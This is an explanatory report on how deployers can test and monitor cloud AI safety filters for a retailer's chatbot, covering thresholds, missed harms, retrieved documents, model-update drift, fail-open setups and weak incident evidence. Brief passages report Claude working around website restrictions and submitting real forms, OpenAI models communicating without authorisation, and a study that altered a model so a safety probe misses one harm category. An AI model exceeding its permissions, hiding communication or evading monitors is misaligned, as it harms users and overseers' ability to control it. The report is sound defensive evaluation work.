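The providers' advice on which filter setting to start with is confusing, partly because they use "high" in opposite ways. *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro*, a post by AWS staff republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub, recommends starting with "HIGH" filter strength. This is Amazon's most sensitive setting and blocks text even when the filter has low confidence that it is harmful, whereas Google's "High" is its least sensitive setting. Microsoft advises customers to "start restrictive, then relax" by beginning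 with higher severity thresholds, but a higher threshold on its scale blocks less.

In a silent run, the retailer can avoid this problem by using the most sensitive setting and recording the score or level of every flag. It can then use those records to work out what each less sensitive setting would have blocked.

Customers don't get the new protection during a silent run. If the retailer already has a filter, it can leave that one on and run the new one alongside it. Uber does this with each new set of rules. Pal and colleagues describe how Uber compares the new rules' decisions with those of the active ones, then lets the new rules block in a limited rollout before they take over completely. The retailer should also measure the delay the service adds. Microsoft says its filters add roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they check the text.

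### Including the retrieved documents

When a chatbot looks up documents to answer a question, the safety service may check all the text the chatbot receives or only part of it, depending on the deployer's settings. AWS lets deployers check only the customer's input and skip search results and earlier messages. Microsoft's service looks for hidden instructions in documents only if the application marks where each document begins and ends. If the retailer tests the service on customers' questions alone, the test may be quite different from what runs in production.

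Harmless documents can change a filter's decision. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five filters on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five related passages from Wikipedia. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means looking up documents for a model to use.) All five filters were downloadable models, not cloud services. Three were versions of Meta's Llama Guard filter, and two were OpenAI's gpt-oss models instructed to act as filters.

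Adding the passages changed 10.9% of the decisions on average, and 72% of those changes turned a correct decision into a wrong one. The share of harmful requests that the filters missed rose by about seven percentage points. Llama Guard 4 did worst. Its decision changed on 24% of the requests, and about 90% of those changes were from right to wrong, so its detection rate fell by roughly 19 percentage points.

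The filters were a little steadier when they checked a model's answers, where the passages changed 8.4% of decisions. The researchers labelled 150 of these changes by hand, and 64% were for the worse. That sample is small, but the result agrees with the much larger test on requests.

One passage was enough to cause most of the changes, and adding more made little difference. Giving the gpt-oss models more time to reason and telling the filters about the documents helped only slightly. Random Wikipedia passages affected most of the filters less than related passages did, so a tester who adds filler text could underestimate the problem. The retailer should instead replay its labelled questions with the documents its chatbot retrieved for them.

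A test made of single messages would miss problems that depend on earlier messages. The AWS staff give the example of a filter that blocks the subject of bananas. A customer asks whether the shop sells bananas, gets a refusal and then asks to book a flight. If the service checks the whole conversation each time, it also blocks the flight request, because the word "bananas" is still in the history. The staff recommend checking only the latest message or the last few, but acknowledge that some attacks extend over several turns.

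### What the flags reveal

Suppose the service detects 90% of the retailer's harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Over the month, it gives these results:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Its precision is 900/10,890, or about 8%, so 11 of every 12 customers it flags have done nothing wrong. A better filter with the same detection rate and a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise 999 false alarms. Its precision would be about 47%, so more than half of its flags would still be wrong. When harm is this rare, a seemingly negligible difference in false positive rate determines whether the flags are useful to staff.

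Precision is also the easiest of these figures to measure. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen flags and find 25 harmful conversations, they can estimate precision at 8.3%, with an interval of about 6% to 12%. They could not estimate it from the number of flags alone. A rise from 10,890 flags to 15,000 could mean more attacks, more false alarms or a popular new product whose name triggers the filter.

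### Estimating what the service missed

The 100 misses are among 989,110 unflagged conversations, or about one in 9,900. If the reviewers read 3,000 unflagged conversations chosen at random, they have about a 74% chance of finding none of the misses. Finding nothing harmful in that sample therefore would not show that the service misses almost nothing.

The rule of three gives the largest number of misses reasonably compatible with this result. If a share *q* of the unflagged conversations is harmful, the chance of finding none in *n* is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. For 3,000 conversations, 3/*n* is 0.1%, which allows up to about 989 misses among the 989,110 unflagged conversations. The service caught 900, so its detection rate could be as low as 900/1,889, or 48%. After days of reading, the retailer could not tell whether the service catches nine in ten harmful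 conversations or fewer than half.

The reviewers would have to read about 99,000 unflagged conversations to find ten misses. Four other methods take less work, but each has a bias that the retailer needs to know about.

**Reading more of the borderline cases.** Suppose 20,000 unflagged conversations scored just below the threshold, and 60 of the 100 misses are among them. If reviewers read 2,000 of these, they should find about six misses and multiply by ten to estimate 60. They find far more misses per hour than they would by reading at random, but only misses that scored just below the threshold. If the retailer used only this method, it would overlook the other 40 misses and estimate the detection rate at 900/960, or 94%.

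The other 40 misses have low scores, perhaps because the service has no category for that kind of harm. The retailer should also read some of the low-scoring conversations and scale up the results for each group separately. This removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain. If the retailer read 1,000 of the remaining 969,110 conversations and found no misses, that group could still contain about 2,900.

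**Planting test cases.** The retailer can send the service 100 harmful conversations and count how many it flags. If it flags 90, the detection rate is probably between about 83% and 94%, a much more precise estimate than the random sample can give. But that range applies only to conversations like the planted ones. Staff tend to write attacks they already know about, in clearer language than real attackers use. The retailer should base some cases on real complaints and ask people who don't know the filter's categories to write others. It should also run planted cases through a test copy of the chatbot, so that they don't trigger real refunds.

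A second detector, such as another filter or a language model given the retailer's policy, can search the same conversations, and reviewers can check what it flags. If the two detectors make unrelated errors, the retailer can estimate the total number of harmful conversations. It multiplies the number caught by one detector by the number caught by the other, then divides by the number caught by both. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second.

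Suppose the second detector finds 600 harmful conversations and the service caught 540 of them. The estimated total is 900 × 600 / 540, or 1,000, which is correct. But two filters often catch the same crude messages and miss the same subtle ones. If the service had caught 580 of the 600, the estimate would be 931. The retailer would then believe the service had missed 31 conversations when it had missed 100. This method usually makes a service look better than it is, so it is more useful for finding examples of misses than for counting them.

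**Collecting complaints.** The retailer should follow Google Cloud's recommendation to give users a way to report wrong blocks, since customers who are wrongly blocked have a reason to complain. A fraudster who got a customer's address from the chatbot has no reason to report it, and the customer may never learn that the chatbot was involved. Complaints are better at revealing wrong refund dates, because customers notice when the money doesn't arrive. They can also reveal kinds of harm that the policy omits, which labelling under that policy would miss.

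If these methods give very different answers, the retailer should report the range. For example, the service might detect 90% of planted cases, while the random sample is also consistent with a detection rate of 48%. The two results are compatible, because the planted cases may be the kinds the service detects well.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the records from the silent run allow the retailer to compare three thresholds:

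| Setting | Detection rate | False positive rate | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90% | 1% | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Middle | 75% | 0.1% | 250 | 999 | 43% |
| Strict | 50% | 0.01% | 500 | 100 | 83% |

Moving from the sensitive to the middle setting adds 150 misses and removes 8,991 false alarms, or about 60 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. The sensitive setting is therefore worth using only if a miss is more than about 60 times as harmful as a false alarm. Likewise, the strict setting is best if a miss is less than about 3.6 times as harmful.

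Most misses do no damage, so the retailer should use the average cost of a miss. If one miss in 100 leads to a loss of $5,000, that average is $50. If a wrong block costs $2 in staff time and lost goodwill, the ratio is 25, and the middle setting is best, at about $14,500 a month compared with about $25,000 for either of the others. The estimate of one in 100 is the weakest part of this calculation, because it requires evidence about incidents rather than flags. The retailer should try several values for it and see whether the best setting changes.

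Different kinds of harm need different thresholds because some are more serious than others. Revealing a customer's address could put someone in danger, while an insult to a chatbot hurts nobody. Google Cloud also recommends separate settings for customers' messages and the model's answers.

The service doesn't have to block everything it flags. AWS suggests sending some cases to human reviewers. The retailer could block at the middle setting and have staff read the 9,141 other conversations that the sensitive setting flags. They would find 150 more harmful ones, or one for every 61 they read.

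The retailer may not be able to adjust the threshold as finely as it would like, because the scores from Amazon's detect-only interface come in steps, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API*, another republished AWS post. The severity scores in AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores* are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.65 would then have the same effect as one of 0.7.

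Finally, the retailer should choose the threshold on one part of its labelled data and measure the result on another, because the threshold that scores best on any one sample does so partly by luck. Near-copies of a message should all go into the same part, so that the retailer doesn't test the threshold on messages nearly identical to those used to choose it.

### How extra rules changed Uber's filter

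Adding rules to a filter can involve the same trade-off as lowering its threshold. Pal and colleagues tested several versions of Uber's filter on 2,000 messages to and from imaginary agents for banking, travel, email and workplace chat. The filter was supposed to block the 996 messages that were either attacks or requests outside the agent's job.

| Rules given to the filter | Correctly blocked, of 996 | Wrongly blocked, of 1,004 |
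|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 747 (75.0%) | 37 (3.7%) |
| Refined list of allowed requests | 949 (95.3%) | 36 (3.6%) |
| Lists of allowed and forbidden requests | 976 (98.0%) | 82 (8.2%) |

Most of the gain in detection appears by the middle row, with no increase in wrong blocks. From the first row to the last, detection rose from 75% to 98% and wrong blocks more than doubled. Adding the list of forbidden requests stopped 27 more messages and wrongly blocked 46 more, or about 1.7 wrong blocks for each extra message stopped. Pal and colleagues concluded that the list of allowed requests worked best alone.

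The last step looks far worse at the retailer's prevalence. At the same rates, it would catch 27 more harmful conversations a month and wrongly block about 46,000 more harmless ones, or about 1,700 for each extra catch. A test in which half of the messages should be blocked can hide this problem by showing nearly equal increases in correct and wrong blocks.

The comparison is rough, because many of the 996 messages were harmless requests sent to the wrong agent, such as asking a banking assistant about a hotel. These requests are probably much more common than attacks, and they account for most of the improvement. Between the first and last versions, detection of requests outside the agent's job rose from 57.3% to 96.8%, while detection of attacks rose from 92.6% to 99.2%. A deployer who wants to prevent harm would therefore gain much less than the overall improvement.

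The test also favoured the filter, since the researchers based the labels on the same lists of allowed requests that they gave it. They revised the lists after studying the filter's errors on the test messages, which could have inflated the scores further. To check this, they divided the data and tested each revision on messages that had not influenced it. Accuracy still rose from 92.4% to 96.0%, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the lists to the test messages.

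### Testing again after every change

Replacing the chatbot's model, rewriting its instructions or adding documents can all change the content the service checks. Microsoft tells customers to repeat their measurements whenever they change their filters. The provider can also change the service itself, as AWS does when it updates the models behind its filters. AWS offers numbered versions of a customer's configuration that cannot change, but each version is a snapshot of the customer's policies, so it probably does not prevent changes to the models.

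A threshold can stop working even if the filter still ranks messages well. Shire and Kim (2026) studied this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* using probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal calculations as it processes a prompt. They trained each probe on one version of a model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then replaced the model with a related version without changing the probe or threshold. They tested research probes on publicly available models, not cloud services.

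| Model change | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts detected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, basic version to chat version | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B chat version, v0.1 to v0.2 | Fell by about 95% | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

AUC, which measures ranking regardless of the threshold, barely changed in either case. The update had shifted the scores of harmful and harmless prompts together, so their order stayed much the same while many prompts crossed the fixed threshold. For the retailer, a rise like the first would mean about 151,000 false alarms a month instead of about 10,000, which staff would notice at once. The second change would be more dangerous because staff could mistake fewer flags and complaints for an improvement.

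The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. Eight of the ten increases came from a group in which nearly every update turned a basic model into a chat model, a change few deployers would make to a running application. Of the nine updates to later versions or training stages, two at least doubled the rate and one cut it by at least half. The two groups also differed in their data and in how the probes read the prompts, so the type of update may not explain the difference in results.

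Cloud services may be less prone to this problem because a separate classifier gives a customer's message the same score whichever model answers it. Updating the chatbot's model would change only the answers that the output filter checks. An update to the provider's own classifier is more similar, since it could shift the scores while the retailer's threshold stays the same. Shire and Kim's results do not show how often that happens, but they do show that a provider could truthfully report an unchanged AUC while the retailer's false alarms multiplied.

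Shire and Kim found a partial remedy that needs no new labels. They scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and moved the threshold until it again flagged 1% of them. This brought the false positive rate back to within about 2% of its target in all nine comparisons where they tried it, but it did not always restore detection. For the first model in the table, the probe detected 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the correction.

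The stored prompts have to be harmless. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the ten highest scores determine the threshold. When Shire and Kim replaced ten prompts with harmful ones that scored very high, the threshold rose so far that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A retailer that built its reference set from unchecked traffic could accidentally raise its threshold in the same way.

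You also can't tell from harmless prompts alone whether a service has become worse at detecting one kind of harm. In another experiment, Shire and Kim altered a model so that the probe would miss one category of harmful prompts. Some of these attacks passed both an AUC check and a check based on harmless prompts. A check using labelled harmful prompts caught them, but the researchers designed it after seeing the results.

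The retailer should therefore keep a fixed set of harmless and harmful conversations, with their documents, and send it through the service every week. If the decisions change while the settings and texts stay the same, the provider has probably changed something. The retailer can then repeat the full test on recent traffic, because the fixed set will resemble real traffic less as customers and attackers change what they write.

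## How applications fail with a safety service in place

A fixed test set can show that a service still makes the same decisions about the same texts, but not whether the running application sends every message to the service or what it does with the results. If the application skips messages or mishandles the results, customers may have no protection, and the deployer can easily mistake the lack of flags for a sign that nothing is wrong.

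Comparing the number of messages the application handled with the number the service finished checking reveals many of these failures. If the retailer's chatbot answered a million messages last month and the service returned 940,000 results, 60,000 messages went through unchecked. The retailer can see this only if it counts skipped and failed checks separately from clean results.

### Text that the service never reads

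According to AWS, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails does not examine reasoning blocks, the notes that some models write while working towards an answer. This matters little if the application discards the notes. But if a shop shows them to customers, they could reveal another customer's address that the service would have masked in the answer.

Some models also don't accept requests that include a guardrail. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 among them. A request to these models fails with a guardrail and succeeds without one. A developer who switches models in a hurry might fix the error by deleting the guardrail, and the chatbot would then run normally with no filter. A sudden drop in the number of checks on the day of the switch would be a sign of this. AWS has a separate interface that checks text for any model, but the developer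 has to add it.

Adding one safeguard can stop others from screening some text. For Amazon's groundedness check, the application marks which text is the source and which is the customer's question. AWS says all the other filters then skip both, unless the developer also marks them for general screening. A shop that adds the check to catch wrong refund dates could therefore stop screening customers' questions for prompt attacks. The message count would look normal because the service still returns a result each time. The shop can find such gaps by putting a harmful sentence in each place where text enters the application, such as the question, a retrieved document and an uploaded file, and checking which ones the service flags.

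Microsoft's and Google's services also leave some content unchecked. Azure's built-in filter does not cover audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. Its groundedness filter works only in four regions, and only when the application streams the answer, displaying it while the model is still writing. When Model Armor runs inside Google's platform for building agents, it doesn't screen documents or uploaded files, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. Developers have to send those to Model Armor separately.

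### Unsupported languages and long texts

AWS warns in *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* that its filters are "ineffective" in languages it does not support. Supported languages differ by filter. On the older Classic tier, the content filters support only English, French and Spanish, while the personal data filter supports 17 languages, including German. A German shop on that tier would see regular flags for personal data and might conclude that the whole service was working. Even the newer Standard tier supports Hausa and Zulu for denied topics but not for content filters. A deployer can check for this problem by counting each filter's flags by language. If a filter has flagged nothing in German for months, it probably doesn't work well in German.

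Google tested Model Armor's main filters in nine languages and warns that quality may vary in others. Until February 2026, Model Armor skipped a request if it detected a different language from the one the developer had specified, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. If a shop had specified English for every request, Model Armor would not have screened its Turkish messages. Model Armor now evaluates text in the specified language, so it would screen the shop's Turkish messages as if they were English.

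A score can also look valid when it isn't. In July 2024, Microsoft's groundedness check supported only English but accepted text in any language, according to Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*. A deployer who sent it Portuguese answers would have received results without an error message.

Length limits cause similar gaps. In August 2026, Google raised the limit for Model Armor's content and prompt-attack filters to 65,536 tokens (the units into which a model divides text), or about 262,000 characters. According to Google Cloud, if a text exceeds the limit and the filter finds nothing, it returns "EXECUTION_SKIPPED" rather than "NO_MATCH_FOUND". An application that blocks only on "MATCH_FOUND" would let the text through in either case. Amazon's groundedness check accepts up to 100,000 characters of source text but only 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words, for the customer's question,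 and a complaint about a lost parcel could easily be longer.

### Filters left off or reset

A guardrail in an AWS account does not protect an agent until someone attaches it, according to AWS's *Implement safeguards for your application by associating a guardrail with your agent*.

Later changes can undo a correct setup. If a developer updates a guardrail and leaves out the tier setting for the groundedness check, AWS resets the check to the Classic tier. That tier lowers an answer's score for reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. A shop would probably notice a sudden rise in blocked answers.

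Some deployers connect to Amazon's service through a gateway, software that passes traffic between an application and a model. MuleSoft's gateway uses the working draft of a guardrail by default, according to the company's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy*. An employee who tested looser settings in the draft could therefore change what the live chatbot blocks. MuleSoft recommends using a numbered version for live applications.

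The clearest public example of filters left off involves an AI developer's own filters, not a cloud safety service. Anthropic has filters that stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so there were no records that could have alerted anyone.

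After eleven months without a filter, Anthropic had one of its models search every message people sent in that period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The missing filter may therefore have caused no incident, but that conclusion depends on how much the model missed. The lesson for deployers is to keep the record of whether a check ran separate from the filter, so that one setting can't turn off both.

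### When the service is unavailable

A safety service can crash, respond too slowly or lose its connection. The application then either lets the message through ("fails open") or blocks it ("fails closed"). If the deployer has never chosen between the two, the application may fail open without the deployer knowing.

| How the application uses the service | What happens if the check fails | What the deployer can see |
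|---|---|---|
| Azure's built-in filter | The request completes without filtering | An error inside an otherwise normal response |
| Model Armor inside Google's agent platform | Google's platform can skip the check and continue | Nothing in the response; the deployer has to turn on logging |
| Amazon's service through MuleSoft's gateway | The gateway rejects the request, unless the deployer has chosen to fail open | Error 503 when the gateway rejects a request |

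Microsoft tells developers to look for the error, which contains the message "The contents are not filtered". The response still has the code that normally indicates success, so an application that checks only the code will miss the error. In the forum thread *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, developers who appear to have been using Azure reported the error when their applications called tools, and one had been getting it for four days.

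Missed screening is harder to detect with Google's Model Armor. Promptfoo, a company that makes testing software, points out in *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* that a normal answer "does not prove that screening ran". MuleSoft adds a header, a short label, to every response it has checked, so a response without one probably went unchecked.

Failing open can still be the better choice. Suppose the service is unavailable for a random 1,000 of the retailer's million monthly conversations. About one of those 1,000 would be harmful. At the earlier estimates of $50 per miss and $2 per wrong block, letting them all through would cost about $50 a month, and blocking them about $2,000. The result would be different for an agent that can move money, because a single miss could be far more expensive. It would also change if failures were not random. For instance, very long messages may be more likely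 to time out, and harmful messages may be more common among them.

### Flags that come too late or that nobody reads

Streaming an answer makes a chatbot feel faster, but the customer can read the beginning before the service has checked the end. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* warns that unsafe text may appear briefly before Kong's gateway cuts the answer off. MuleSoft's gateway doesn't check streamed answers at all. With Amazon's groundedness check, an answer that doesn't address the question may be flagged only after the customer has received all of it. The log would then show a correct detection that came too late to protect the customer. A deployer can find these cases by recording what appeared on the customer's screen and comparing it with the flagged answers.

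Cutting off an answer can also create an error. When Azure's filter stops a streamed answer partway, it adds a code to show that the text is incomplete, and the application has to act on that code. If the shop's application ignored it, a customer might read that she can return any item within 30 days and never see the exception for opened goods that would have followed.

Other flags arrive in time but go only to a log. In Redpanda's software for managing AI agents, for example, findings from Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks appear in a record of the agent's activity and never block anything, so someone has to read the record and decide what to do. People can miss the significance of a warning even when they see it. According to a letter from the US congressman Casar, an OpenAI team noticed unauthorised communication by the company's models in late May 2026 but did not escalate it. A deployer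 can test its own process by choosing 20 old flags at random and finding out who handled each one, how soon and with what result.

### Agents that do harm without writing anything harmful

An agent can cause harm through a tool call, which is an instruction to other software such as a payment system. Suppose the shop's agent refunds $900 to the wrong account and then writes, "Your refund is on its way." A filter that checks only the final answer would miss the mistake because the message itself looks harmless.

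The shop could screen the tool call as well, but this often takes extra work. AWS warns in *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, a summary reposted on thenote.app, that filters attached to the model can't screen the data an agent exchanges with its tools. AWS's sample code adds checks on the user's message, the details of a tool call before it runs, and the tool's result. According to the *Bedrock Guardrails* page for agentgateway, another gateway, its request check reads tool results by default but not the details of tool calls.

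Reading the tool call may not be enough either. "Refund $900 to account 4417" is a normal instruction if the customer paid $900 from that account and a serious error if she didn't. A classifier that looks for hate, violence or prompt attacks can't distinguish these cases, but the payment system can if the shop gives it a rule that refunds must go to the original account and can't exceed the original payment. Such failures also appear in the payment records as refunds with no matching order or complaint. Actions can also go wrong without an attacker. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

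### What a service could have caught in well-known cases

News reports about chatbot failures seldom mention which safety service was running, if any, but readers can still ask which kind of check could have caught the error.

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could travel first and claim the airline's discount for bereaved passengers afterwards, which contradicted the airline's own web page. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars. A content filter would have passed the chatbot's answer because its tone was polite and harmless. A groundedness check could have flagged the answer if the application had supplied that web page as the source. But such checks miss many errors, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked.

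New York City's chatbot for business owners is a closer example, because it ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services. The journalist Colin Lecher reported in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) that it told employers they could take a share of workers' tips, which is illegal. Microsoft applies content filters to Azure's language models by default, so one was probably running. The filter isn't designed to catch bad legal advice, which falls outside its four categories.

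Wrong answers about elections are the same kind of error. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), found that 12% of chatbots' answers to general questions in English could seriously mislead voters. Two answers from the model Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day.

A company may object that a test used the wrong version of its chatbot. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that Meta did so in 2024 after a test of election answers. Meta said that the testers had used Llama 2, a model for developers, and that when people asked its public chatbot the same questions, it directed most of them to election authorities.

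The objection is reasonable for judging what the public sees on a company's own website. But testing the developer interface is more relevant to deployers, because they build on it. A shop that pays to use the model behind a well-known chatbot can't assume it also gets that chatbot's safeguards.

The same problem can occur within one provider's tools. *Why content filtering for chinese not working for OpenAI chat api* (Chooi, 2023) describes a harmful message in Chinese that triggered Azure's filter on Microsoft's trial page. When Chooi sent the same message with the same settings from an application, the filter rated it safe. This is one customer's report, and Microsoft has changed the service since. But a deployer can easily rule out the problem by sending its test messages through the live chatbot, as a customer would.

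## Whether incidents fall when a service is switched on

News reports of chatbot failures can't show how often a safety service prevents one, because journalists don't report failures that didn't happen. To measure this, a deployer would need to compare incidents in the same application with the service on and off. The AWS and Microsoft customer stories below don't make that comparison. The closest evidence comes from a laboratory test, a delivery company's account of its own filters, and studies of Facebook comments and cyber insurance claims.

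### What customer stories measure

On its product page for Guardrails, AWS features two customers: Remitly, which transfers money abroad, and KONE, which makes and repairs lifts.

Remitly introduced an AI support assistant in 2024. In *Remitly’s AI-Powered Support Slashes Response Times by 75%*, two of its staff, Tiwari and Terrell (2024), report that customers now spend 75% less time with support and rate the assistant about as highly as human agents, and that support solves more than 74% of problems at the first contact. They don't mention Amazon or count wrong answers, leaked data or lost money. A customer who gets the wrong arrival date for a transfer may leave satisfied, and the company could count the case as solved.

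KONE's assistant answers technicians' questions about repairs. AWS (2025) reports that 100 technicians tried it for three months without anyone opting out, and that about 1,500 people in 11 countries now use it. AWS calls the guidance "highly accurate" but gives no figure, and the story does not mention Guardrails. Bad advice about a lift could lead to repeat visits, breakdowns or injuries, but AWS gives no data on any of these. In a shorter summary, AWS presents the project as "responsible AI" and says the assistant helps over 40,000 technicians a day, but the longer story gives 40,000 as KONE's eventual goal.

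PitCrew, which builds AI agents for financial firms, uses the Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon's Guardrails to review marketing posts and regulatory forms. AWS says posts that used to wait three days for review now clear in 30 seconds, and cross-referencing that took two weeks now takes 30 minutes. AWS gives no error rate for the old review or the new one. In Amazon's own test of these checks, about one approval in 18 was wrong. If PitCrew's customers used to catch such errors by hand, the faster review could let more misleading posts reach the public.

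The financial company Chime uses Guardrails to remove personal data from call transcripts. AWS describes the benefit as letting a whole team concentrate on customers instead of taking notes.

Microsoft makes a more direct claim about safety. South Australia's education department built a school chatbot, EdChat, with Azure AI Content Safety as its filter. About 1,500 students and 150 teachers at eight schools tried it for eight weeks. Microsoft's *EdChat* (2024) calls students' freedom to type what they liked "a practical evaluation" of the filter and quotes an official who concluded that EdChat was safe for schools. Microsoft doesn't report how many messages the filter blocked, how many harmful answers got through, or what the same model would have done without the filter.

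The trial was also small, with roughly 300 active users, about 20% of the students. Even if none of them came to harm, the true rate could be as high as 1% by the rule of three. At that rate, about 40 of the roughly 4,000 students who used EdChat in the longer pilot that followed would have come to harm.

The South Australia Department for Education then commissioned an outside review of the longer pilot. According to the department's *EdChat* page, the review "focused on uptake and usage". The charts listed in the review's appendix, the department's *EdChat* (2024), cover users, school subjects and teachers' tasks, but not blocked messages or harmful answers. The findings listed in the department's announcement of the chatbot's wider release, *AI tool to roll out to all public high schools* (2025), were also about use.

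The 16 pilot schools got EdChat at different times between July 2023 and mid-2024. A researcher could use those dates to compare student welfare before and after the chatbot arrived, but not to measure the filter's effect, because the filter was on from the first day. The department would have had to vary the filter's settings between schools to measure that.

EdChat's filter could prevent harm that a count of blocked answers wouldn't measure. When a student's message triggers the filter, the school may get a notification, which goes to the principal by default. A student who writes about self-harm might then get help from a teacher, even if the model would have answered well. But the department doesn't monitor messages in real time, and a school may not hear about an evening message until the next school day.

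### Blocked messages and harms avoided

Some deployers report how many attacks their safeguards stopped. The UK government tested GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions about public services, in two pilots with about 26,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 508 jailbreak attempts, about 2% of the questions, and says the safeguards stopped all of them.

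The latest version of the assistant runs Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, but the result isn't evidence that Amazon's safety service works. The government told Parliament that the team had worked on the safeguards with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page that collects ministers' answers.

Not all of the 508 blocked attempts would have caused harm, because Claude might have refused many of them anyway and some of the answers would have hurt no one.

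The count can also leave out attempts that nobody noticed. Staff reviewed 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from the first pilot, which had 23,838 questions. Even if that sample was random and contained no successful jailbreaks, the 95% upper bound for the whole pilot would be about 66, by the rule of three.

The number of harmful answers a filter prevents depends on how much its mistakes overlap with the model's. Suppose users send a chatbot 1,000 harmful requests, and the model refuses 950 and answers 50. A filter detects 90% of the 1,000 requests. The table compares two such filters.

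| | Misses unrelated to the model's | Misses concentrated where the model also fails |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of the 950 requests the model refuses | 855 | 885 |
| Flagged, of the 50 requests the model answers | 45 | 15 |
| Total flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Harmful answers that still get through | 5 | 35 |

Both filters have the same detection rate, and both deployers would see 900 blocks on their dashboards, but the first filter cuts harmful answers by 90% and the second by 30%. The second result is plausible because a disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the filter. The reduction in harmful answers depends on the detection rate among requests the model would otherwise answer.

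A deployer can use a test copy of the chatbot to measure what share of harmful answers the filter would prevent, without putting customers at risk. It turns the filter off, sends a set of harmful requests and keeps the ones that get a harmful answer. It then runs the filter on only those requests. This takes many requests. If 5% get a harmful answer, the deployer needs to send 1,000 to find 50 failures. Even then, if the filter catches 45 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 79% to 96%.

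*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports a laboratory test at the University of Southern California. It used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small, freely available language model, and Jev, a filter that returns the probability that a text is harmful. Neither is a cloud safety service. The test compared the model alone, the model with a filter on prompts, and a version that blocked only the highest-scoring prompts and checked the model's answers to doubtful ones.

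| | Model alone | Filter on prompts | Filter plus check of doubtful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts blocked, of 720 | 0 | 698 | 668 |
| Harmful prompts answered, of 720 | 527 (73.2%) | 17 (2.4%) | 40 (5.6%) |
| Safe prompts refused, of 250 | 3 (1.2%) | 27 (10.8%) | 10 (4.0%) |

The prompt filter blocked 698 harmful prompts, but the number answered fell by only 510, because the model would have refused the other 188 anyway. Even 510 is more than the number of harmful answers prevented, because the researchers counted any reply without a refusal phrase as an answer. One of them read 40 of the model's replies to harmful prompts and found that six were harmless. If the same share of the 510 were harmless, the filter prevented about 430 harmful answers, or roughly six for every ten prompts it blocked.

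In this test, the filter caught 96.8% of the harmful prompts that the model answered and 97.4% of those it refused, so the filter's misses had little to do with the model's. This result is close to the first column in the invented example. But Qwen2.5-1.5B refused only 193 of the 720 prompts, so most of the prompts it answered were blunt and easy to detect. A stronger model would refuse more of those, and the prompts it still answered would probably be harder for a filter to catch too.

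The 10.8% refusal rate overstates how often ordinary customers would be refused, because the safe prompts came from a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to choke an opponent in judo. Checking doubtful answers brought the rate down to 4.0%, but it also allowed 23 more answers to harmful prompts. The check was unreliable, since six of the 13 answers it blocked were harmless.

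### DoorDash's account of its own filters

The delivery company DoorDash uses software called SafeChat to screen messages, images and calls between couriers and customers. It reports that low- and medium-severity safety incidents have fallen by 50% since SafeChat launched (Pereira, 2025, *SafeChat*).

Pereira doesn't define an incident, say which dates were compared or report what happened to severe incidents, and there is no comparison group. SafeChat also does more than filter messages. It can let couriers drop a delivery without penalty, end abusive calls and refer repeat offenders to staff, who may suspend them. Any of these features could explain some of the fall. If DoorDash counts each abusive message that someone receives as an incident, blocking messages would reduce the count automatically.

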